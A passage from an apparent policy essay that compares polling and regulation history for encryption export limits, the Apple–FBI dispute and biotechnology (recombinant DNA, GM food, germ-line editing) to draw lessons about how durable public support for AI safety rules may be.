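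Industry groups supported their case with figures. In 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that export limits would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The 1993 count shows that rivals existed, but not how many customers they took, and the top of the 1998 projection was nearly three times the bottom. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when the government launched Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claim. He thought products might have sold abroad if each country's own courts had controlled the keys. The claim that safety rules would make America lose its AI lead has also had little testing.

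Clinton loosened the limits in stages. In 1996 he let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way to recover the keys. More than 50 companies joined an alliance to work on key recovery, but it is unclear how many meant to deliver. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security and belonged to the alliance, attacked the idea in the New York Times a year later. By his account, Clinton told him that Bidzos had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were urging caution.

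The administration dropped the condition in 1998, and in September 1999 it announced that it would end nearly all the export limits. The White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) lists the Attorney General and the deputy defence secretary among the officials presenting the change. According to the trade news site CIOL, observers thought Clinton was acting just before events could force him to. A federal court had ruled against the limits in May, Congress was considering several bills, and industry pressure threatened the Democrats' chances in the 2000 election. InternetNews' *Ad Campaign Launched To Fight Encryption Limits* describes how a coalition of opponents of the limits had also bought television and web advertisements to build public support.

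By then people were making security arguments on both sides. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, thought that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy American products than Israeli or Russian ones that Washington knew nothing about. The limits also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force some web browsers to use leftover export-grade keys and then crack those keys within hours. But Baker still believes the NSA was right to worry, because criminals and terrorists now use encryption that nobody can break.

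### After 11 September 2001

On 13 and 14 September 2001, pollsters for Newsweek asked 1,001 adults whether they would favour reducing encryption to help the FBI and CIA monitor suspected terrorists, even if this might infringe on people's privacy and affect business. 54% said yes and 39% said no.

The journalist Declan McCullagh first published the result with a shortened question that left out the drawbacks (McCullagh (2001), in *Majority of Americans want anti-encryption laws, poll says*). The pollster sent him the full wording the next day, and he printed it in *Clarification and exact wording of encryption poll question*. The full wording makes the result more impressive, since people chose security after hearing the drawbacks. Yet 72% thought that reducing encryption would do at least something to prevent similar attacks, so at least 18% expected it to help and still didn't favour it.

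The best available guide to how long this mood lasted is a Harris poll question, repeated until 2006, about expanded government monitoring of mobile phones and e-mail. Such monitoring is related to weakening encryption but not the same. *Public Opinion Data on U.S. Attitudes Toward Government Counterterrorism Efforts* (Corning and Singer, 2008) gives the figures.

| Date | Favoured more monitoring |
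|---|---|
| September 2001 | 54% |
| March 2002 | 44% |
| February 2004 | 36% |
| June 2005 | 37% |
| February 2006 | 44% |
| July 2006 | 52% |

The majority disappeared within six months, and support kept falling for about two years. It then recovered almost completely, and Corning and Singer think the July 2005 bombings on the London Underground were probably the reason. If they are right, an attack abroad revived support for a measure at home, much as Chernobyl hardened American opposition to nuclear plants.

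Congress did not weaken encryption when most people supported doing so. Pinsent Masons' *US citizens back tighter encryption controls* reports that a proposal to ban encryption software that shut out government agencies reached the Senate within days of the attacks. In October Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave the authorities broad new surveillance powers but didn't restrict encryption. The agencies instead got some of what they wanted in secret. According to Jarvis and Martin, documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 show that the NSA had spent about a decade trying to break common internet encryption and insert weaknesses into commercial products.

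Polls from these years also show that fewer people support government monitoring when they think of themselves as the target. In August 2002 Pew asked half of its sample about letting the government monitor "your personal telephone calls and e-mails" and the other half the same question without "your". With "your", 22% were in favour; without it, 33% were. The results in December 2006 were almost the same, at 22% and 34%.

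AI safety rules restrict a few companies, which probably helps keep public support high. But some proposals, such as identity checks for people who want to use a powerful model, would affect ordinary users. A poll that asked about checks on "your" account would probably find less support than one that asked about checks on customers in general.

### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used but couldn't get past its password. In February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock it. Apple refused, arguing that such software would also help hackers and foreign governments break into iPhones.

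Five polls over the next few weeks disagreed about whose side the public was on:

| Poll | People asked | For unlocking the phone | For Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports, 17 and 18 February | 1,000 likely voters | 50% | 36% |
| Pew, 18 to 21 February | 1,002 adults | 51% | 38% |
| Ipsos for Reuters, 19 to 23 February | 1,284 adults online | 35% | 46% |
| NBC News and Wall Street Journal, March | 1,200 voters | 42% | 47% |
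| CBS News and New York Times, March | More than 1,000 people | 50% | 45% |

The figures in the table come, in order, from Rasmussen Reports' *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?* (2016), Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016), Ipsos' *Apple and the FBI Topline* (2016), Fortune (2016) and Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2016).

Pew and Ipsos interviewed people at almost the same time, but the FBI led by 13 points in Pew's poll and Apple led by 11 in Ipsos's. iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* attributes the difference to the wording of both polls. Pew gave one argument for each side, but only after an opening question that mentioned "the San Bernardino terrorist attacks". Ipsos explained Apple's fears about hackers and future court orders at some length and gave no argument for the FBI.

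Leaving out one side's argument doesn't fully explain the difference between the polls. The Rasmussen question, which Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2016) prints in full, also gave only Apple's argument, and Apple still lost by 14 points. That question mentioned customers' privacy, while the Ipsos question mentioned hackers and stolen data. People may have found a threat to their own security more persuasive than a threat to privacy in general. Ipsos also polled online and Rasmussen by telephone, so wording may not be the only cause.

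In the Ipsos poll, 46% supported Apple, but 46% also agreed that the government should be able to look at data on Americans' phones to protect against terrorism, another sign that opinion was unsettled. Many people may not have seen the issue as a choice between security and liberty. Krueger, Best and Johnson (2020) found that most Americans in their survey did not think of surveillance as a trade-off between the two, and that messages from leaders shaped their views.

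Party loyalty did not help people decide either. In the Pew poll, 56% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats wanted Apple to unlock the phone (Pew Research Center).

The dispute ended before the courts could settle it, because the FBI reportedly got into the phone with help from another company. In April, senators introduced a bill against encryption that the police couldn't get past. A few months earlier, about 60% of Americans had agreed that companies shouldn't develop technology that kept the police out of online conversations, according to Nextgov (2016). Agree/disagree questions tend to exaggerate support, however. Commentators still expected the bill to fail, predicting a filibuster in the Senate, resistance in the House and a veto from President Obama. Silicon Valley and privacy groups also opposed it.

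### Britain and the European Union

The argument has since moved to Europe. Early in 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British customers rather than build a way in. This time an American security official defended encryption. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, objected that the order could expose Americans' data, and in August she announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October the press reported a new order that covered only British users.

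In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could make messaging companies scan private messages, including encrypted ones, for images of child sexual abuse. German opposition stalled it in October 2025, and the next month the member governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning.

There is little polling on these disputes. *Beyond Buzzwords*, a Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law paper based on a survey about scanning and encryption, argues that most users don't separate security from safety, and that talk of a trade-off between privacy and safety hides this. The centre opposes policies that weaken encryption, so this interpretation supports its own position, but the interpretation also matches what Krueger and colleagues found about surveillance in America.

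### What decided the outcomes

Most Americans opposed the policy in 1994, but it lasted three more years. In 2001 most supported a change in the law that never happened. Organised groups influenced these disputes far more than the public did. Baker explains this by saying that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". He thinks privacy groups are much weaker without industry's support.

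Experts helped mainly by weakening the government's claim to know best. In 1996 the National Research Council, in a study Congress had ordered, advised against any law barring the use of encryption inside the United States. The next year, a group of leading cryptographers concluded that systems for recovering keys would be less secure and more expensive. Jim Dempsey, a privacy advocate who worked on the issue, recalls that after their paper, officials could no longer ask people to trust them.

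The courts' influence is harder to assess. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that computer source code is speech protected by the Constitution. But Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's encryption committee, says the papers sent to the president never treated such cases as important to the policy on keys. The May 1999 ruling against the export limits probably mattered more, since it came only four months before Clinton abandoned them.

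Congress passed none of the main encryption bills, although 258 House members, a majority, sponsored one of them. Industry still won looser export rules because the president could change them without Congress. The Commerce Department, which took over encryption licences in 1996, used the same power when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. An administration that can impose rules without Congress can also easily remove them.

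### What carries over to AI

Public opinion on AI rules is firmer than opinion on encryption was. In 2016, different wording reversed the result of encryption polls, while the AI polls that mention China differ only in the size of the lead for rules. A majority for AI rules is therefore less likely to disappear when the question is reworded. It could still fail to produce a law, as the majority of September 2001 did.

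In the 1990s companies and civil society groups fought on the same side, whereas most groups that want AI safety rules now face an industry that is largely against them. By Baker's reasoning, that leaves them weak, so companies that ask for rules, as Anthropic has, may matter more to the outcome than a few extra points in the polls. But the 1996 export deal is a reason to be wary of voluntary promises, including those in Trump's September 2026 agreement with the industry. Companies joined the 1996 scheme to get export licences, and the government never got the key recovery it wanted.

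The industry overcame the objections of the FBI and the NSA in the 1990s with a purely commercial argument. AI companies can add a military one, so their position looks stronger. But they could lose the military argument if the security agencies decided that unchecked models were more dangerous than slower ones. Their officials would then be asking for the rules, as they did with encryption, and Republican voters would hear the case for testing from people they tend to trust on defence.

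Enforcement should be easier for frontier AI than it was for encryption. One programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote the encryption program PGP, and it spread around the world despite the export limits. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, which is much harder to hide. That advantage disappears once a company publishes a model for anyone to download.

Judge Patel objected that the government could block publication in advance, with no time limit on its decisions and no review by a judge. A law that required federal approval before a company released an AI model might face the same objection, particularly if the company wanted to publish the model's code. Such a challenge might still fail, since a judge in Washington dismissed a similar encryption case the same year. Congress could lower the risk by setting a deadline for each decision and letting companies appeal to a court.

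## Biotechnology

Nuclear power has had accidents, and disputes over encryption intensified after terrorist attacks. Biotechnology has had no such disaster, although people have feared one since the 1970s. It is therefore a good test of whether support for caution lasts when the feared disaster doesn't happen and researchers abroad keep working.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s scientists learned to cut DNA, the molecule that carries genes, and to join pieces from different organisms into recombinant DNA. Many of the experiments put foreign genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some researchers feared the experiments might start an epidemic.

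In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart the work with safeguards after a seven-month pause. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had served on Berg's committee, but by Asilomar he was demanding an end to the pause.

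In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of this research, issued guidelines that required stricter laboratory safeguards for riskier experiments, with airlocks and protective clothing at the top level. The guidelines were not law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Scientists followed them partly out of professional duty and partly because they could lose their NIH funding, and other federal agencies made the few private laboratories comply.

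That same month, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory that Harvard was planning for moderate-risk experiments. Time's *Doomsday* quotes the mayor's fear that something "such as a Frankenstein" could crawl out of it. The city asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a three-month moratorium, later extended to six, and appointed a board of residents that deliberately included no biologists. The board recommended letting the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, and the city made them law in February 1977. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, describes these events in *The Regulatory Environment for Science* (1986) and notes that the moratorium delayed no research, because Harvard hadn't finished the laboratory. Cambridge is therefore weak evidence that people will accept a pause that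 does delay research.

### Why Congress passed nothing

Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, count 14 different bills on recombinant DNA between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978. Democrats proposed all of them. Some would have set up a commission to study the subject, and others would have required licences, with fines or prison for violations. None became law.

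Members of Congress hardly disagreed about the safety standards, since most of the 1977 bills would have applied the NIH guidelines to everyone. They argued about penalties, paperwork and whether a federal law should override stricter local ones, which Congress is now debating again over state AI laws.

Fear was also fading. By 1977 experts had concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in laboratories was very unlikely to become dangerous. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, a press report of the time, describes how some scientists who had first raised the alarm now thought the work could be completely safe. They campaigned hard against the strictest provisions, especially those in a bill by Senator Edward Kennedy, who dropped his support for it that September. Later experience proved them right. A National Academies account quotes a scientist's estimate that between 100,000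 and a million experiments had been done worldwide without "a sniffle".

Universities lobbied too, though not always against legislation. Harvard wanted a federal law that would stop places like Cambridge from making their own rules. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard withdrew its support for a House bill after an amendment softened the wording on federal standards. A senior House Democrat then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement.

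Some biologists also complained that colleagues in countries with looser rules were getting ahead. The complaint was less convincing because Canada and several western European countries had agreed to follow the NIH guidelines.

Fading fear probably mattered most, because it made the lobbying credible to lawmakers, who were hearing reassurance from the same people who had frightened them. Spivak and colleagues add that the benefits were becoming visible, since by 1978 scientists could use the technique to make human insulin. The benefits of frontier AI are visible too, but the debate has so far gone the other way, and the heads of the leading companies were more worried in September 2026 than a few years earlier.

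### What the public wanted ten years later

For the Office of Technology Assessment (1987), the polling firm Louis Harris interviewed 1,273 adults in the autumn of 1986, a decade after the guidelines. No engineered germ had caused an outbreak. These are some of the answers, from a chapter called *The Future of Biotechnology*:

| Question | Yes or agree | No or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Strict regulations are necessary because the potential danger is so great | 77% | 20% |
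| The risks of genetic engineering have been greatly exaggerated | 55% | 37% |
| Research should continue | 82% | 13% |
| Allow small experimental releases into the environment | 82% | 13% |
| Let companies release organisms on a large scale if the risk is very small | 42% | 53% |

At least 32% of people must have agreed both that the danger made strict rules necessary and that others had exaggerated the risks. Some may have agreed with whatever the interviewer read out, but a person can reasonably hold both views. A majority also agreed that unjustified fears had seriously delayed valuable medicines, yet most people still wanted strict rules.

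This was a single survey, so it can't show whether support for regulation was higher in 1977. Optimism seems to have changed little. *Mixed views of biotech* reports that 62% expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, compared with 58% in a Harris poll in 1980, a difference that could be due to chance.

Support for research was almost identical among Republicans (80%) and Democrats (81%), even though Democrats had written all the bills. More than 63% of the people surveyed said they knew little or nothing about genetic engineering, according to The Scientist's *US Doesn't Know Beans About Genes*. One party's sponsorship therefore doesn't always split voters, at least when few of them are paying attention.

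Asked who should decide about large-scale releases, 37% of respondents chose a government agency, 29% an outside scientific body and only 13% the company that made the product. Americans give similar answers about AI. But Congress passed no law reflecting the public's views on biotechnology. In 1996 American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale, although ten years earlier most of the public had opposed commercial releases even if the risk was very small.

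### Modified food in Europe and America

American regulators decided that existing laws were enough for GM crops, and they treated most GM food like any other food. The European Union required a separate approval for each crop, approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and made companies label GM ingredients.

Public opinion in the two places differed less than the rules did. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) reports results from the Eurobarometer, a survey series that repeated its questions across Europe. The table shows the share who thought GM food should be encouraged, among people with an opinion. The last column shows whether farmers grew GM crops in 2010.

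| Country | 1996 | 2002 | 2010 | GM crops in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 61% | 35% | Grown |
| Britain | 52% | 46% | 44% | Not grown, no ban |
| Germany | 47% | 40% | 22% | Banned |
| France | 43% | 28% | 16% | Banned |
| Greece | 49% | 26% | 10% | Banned |
| Austria | 22% | 33% | 23% | Banned |

In surveys for the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, only 26% of Americans favoured bringing GM foods into the food supply in 2001 and 27% in 2006, and opposition fell from 58% to 46%. In Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015), 57% of American adults thought GM food generally unsafe to eat, while 88% of the scientists surveyed thought it safe. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison with Europe, but Americans were plainly not enthusiastic. GM food went on sale anyway, and some of the opposition weakened afterwards.

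The Commission's researchers noticed that support was usually lowest where governments had banned GM crops and among the highest where farmers grew them. A ban may convince people that something is dangerous, or governments may ban what their voters already dislike. In Austria, support was only 22% in 1996, before the country's first ban, so the dislike came first. If policy shapes opinion, an AI testing law could increase support for testing, which would partly offset the thermostatic fall in demand for further rules.

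GM food caused no disaster in Europe, and the researchers trace the loss of confidence in the 1990s to other failures, including contaminated blood and BSE, the cattle disease that spread to people through beef. Britain admitted the probable link between BSE and human deaths in March 1996, and the first large shipments of American GM soya arrived later that year. People who had just heard that officials were wrong about beef had little reason to trust them about soya. Many Americans may judge AI companies the same way after their experience with social media.

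Europe kept its rules despite repeated warnings about competitiveness. In 2010 the industry group EuropaBio complained that the rest of the world had been adopting agricultural biotechnology for 14 straight years, according to Bionity's *EuropaBio Responds to the Eurobarometer on Biotechnology 2010*. In 2006 the United States, Canada and Argentina had also won a World Trade Organization case against Europe's delays.

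One reason the warnings failed is that shoppers saw little benefit in GM food. Falling behind in maize frightened few people, whereas falling behind in AI could weaken a country's defences. Europe's procedures also helped keep the rules in place. When national governments couldn't agree on a crop, the decision fell to the European Commission, which approved many GM crops for import but very few for growing, and several countries banned even those few. Loosening the approval law required the support of a large majority of governments and of the European Parliament, so the law was hard to change. In Washington, the same difficulty of changing the law works against AI rules, because they don't yet exist.

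The rules have started to loosen where opposition was weakest. In the 2010 survey, 33% supported apples with a gene from another species, but 55% supported apples with a gene from wild apples, which breeders could in principle have transferred by ordinary crossing. In 2023 the Commission proposed lighter rules for plants of the second kind, partly to keep European companies competitive, and in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal. Competitive pressure eventually loosened the rules, but only after more than 20 years and for a product that people found less objectionable.

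### Gene-edited babies and the warning about China

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. Such edits change the human germ line, so the girls could pass them on to their own children. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

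In December 2015 Congress added a clause to a spending law that barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to edit the germ line. Spivak and colleagues complain that this cut short a national debate on whether such editing was acceptable. The clause expires with the spending law, so Congress has to renew it, as it did the following year. In 2019, a few months after the Chinese births, a House subcommittee left the clause out, but the full committee put it back.

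American opinion barely moved after the births. In a Pew survey a few months before the births, 72% thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, and 19% thought it appropriate to do so to make a baby more intelligent. In an AP-NORC poll in December 2018, about seven in ten favoured editing to prevent an incurable or fatal inherited disease, and a similar share opposed editing to improve abilities such as intelligence. The questions differed, but in both polls support depended mainly on the purpose of the editing.

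The Chinese births resembled an error by a rival laboratory, but they didn't prompt an American campaign to catch up. Few Americans wanted to lead in this field, and China punished the scientist instead of promoting him. A Chinese AI accident might also strengthen the case for limits if Beijing responded by restraining its own companies. That case would be much harder to make if Beijing denied the accident and carried on.

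In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), set up by Congress, applied the race argument to the whole field. It found that China had pulled ahead in key areas (Axios, *China is beating U.S. in biotech advances, report warns*, 2025). The commission wanted action within three years and feared a setback "from which we may never recover" (quoted in CSIS, *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*). In a later comparison, NSCEB (2026) cites Chinese partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot factories.

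The commission mostly asked for investment, factories and safer supply chains. People could agree with it and still support limits on embryo editing, so its warning is a poor test of whether those limits would survive a race. The closest evidence on public opinion is a survey of over 2,000 adults two months later. Committee of 100's *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washingtons tough approach* (2026) reports that 23% of respondents, and 34% of Republicans, supported a broad ban on Chinese students and researchers coming to do research. The Committee of 100 is a group of prominent Chinese Americans that promotes good relations with China, and its question was about students and researchers rather than gene editing. The result suggests only that the warning had not made most Americans want to cut scientific ties.

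### What made the rules last

Cambridge is the clearest example of how a law can outlast the attention that produced it. In 1980 the Swiss biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a site there. Public opposition was mild, and no biologist testified against the plan. But the 1977 law had created a committee to oversee such work, and the committee called a hearing. In April 1981 the city passed a second law, which required permits and stricter precautions for large-scale production. Few people discussed it, and it was still in force in 1986. The committee created after the first scare had led to a new rule without a second scare, as the last stage of Downs's attention cycle would suggest.

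The rules didn't drive Biogen away either. The company had told the city from the beginning that it would comply, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT are the obvious reasons, but the local rules evidently did little harm.

Caution was less effective when nobody enforced it. Berg's pause lasted seven months. Public support for strict rules survived, and a majority opposed large-scale commercial releases in 1986, but nobody had to act on those views and the releases went ahead.

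The NIH guidelines were still in force after three decades, even though Congress never turned them into law. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, preferred guidelines because he could revise them easily as scientists learned more. In January 1979 he relaxed the requirements for *E. coli* experiments, which removed much of the reason to attack the system. The guidelines also had a permanent committee to interpret them and a funder that could punish anyone who broke them. Whether a rule is law therefore matters less than whether somebody has the power and the duty to enforce it.

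By that standard, the voluntary deal Trump announced with AI companies in September 2026 looks more like Berg's pause. The NIH paid for most of the research it was regulating, while frontier companies get most of their money from investors and private customers. The government could refuse to buy models that hadn't passed outside tests, but a company might decide it could do without those sales.

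Official rules can disappear too, as the limits on exporting encryption did. A temporary law would be safer than an executive order, but its supporters would have to win the argument again when it expired, possibly in a year when few voters were thinking about AI.
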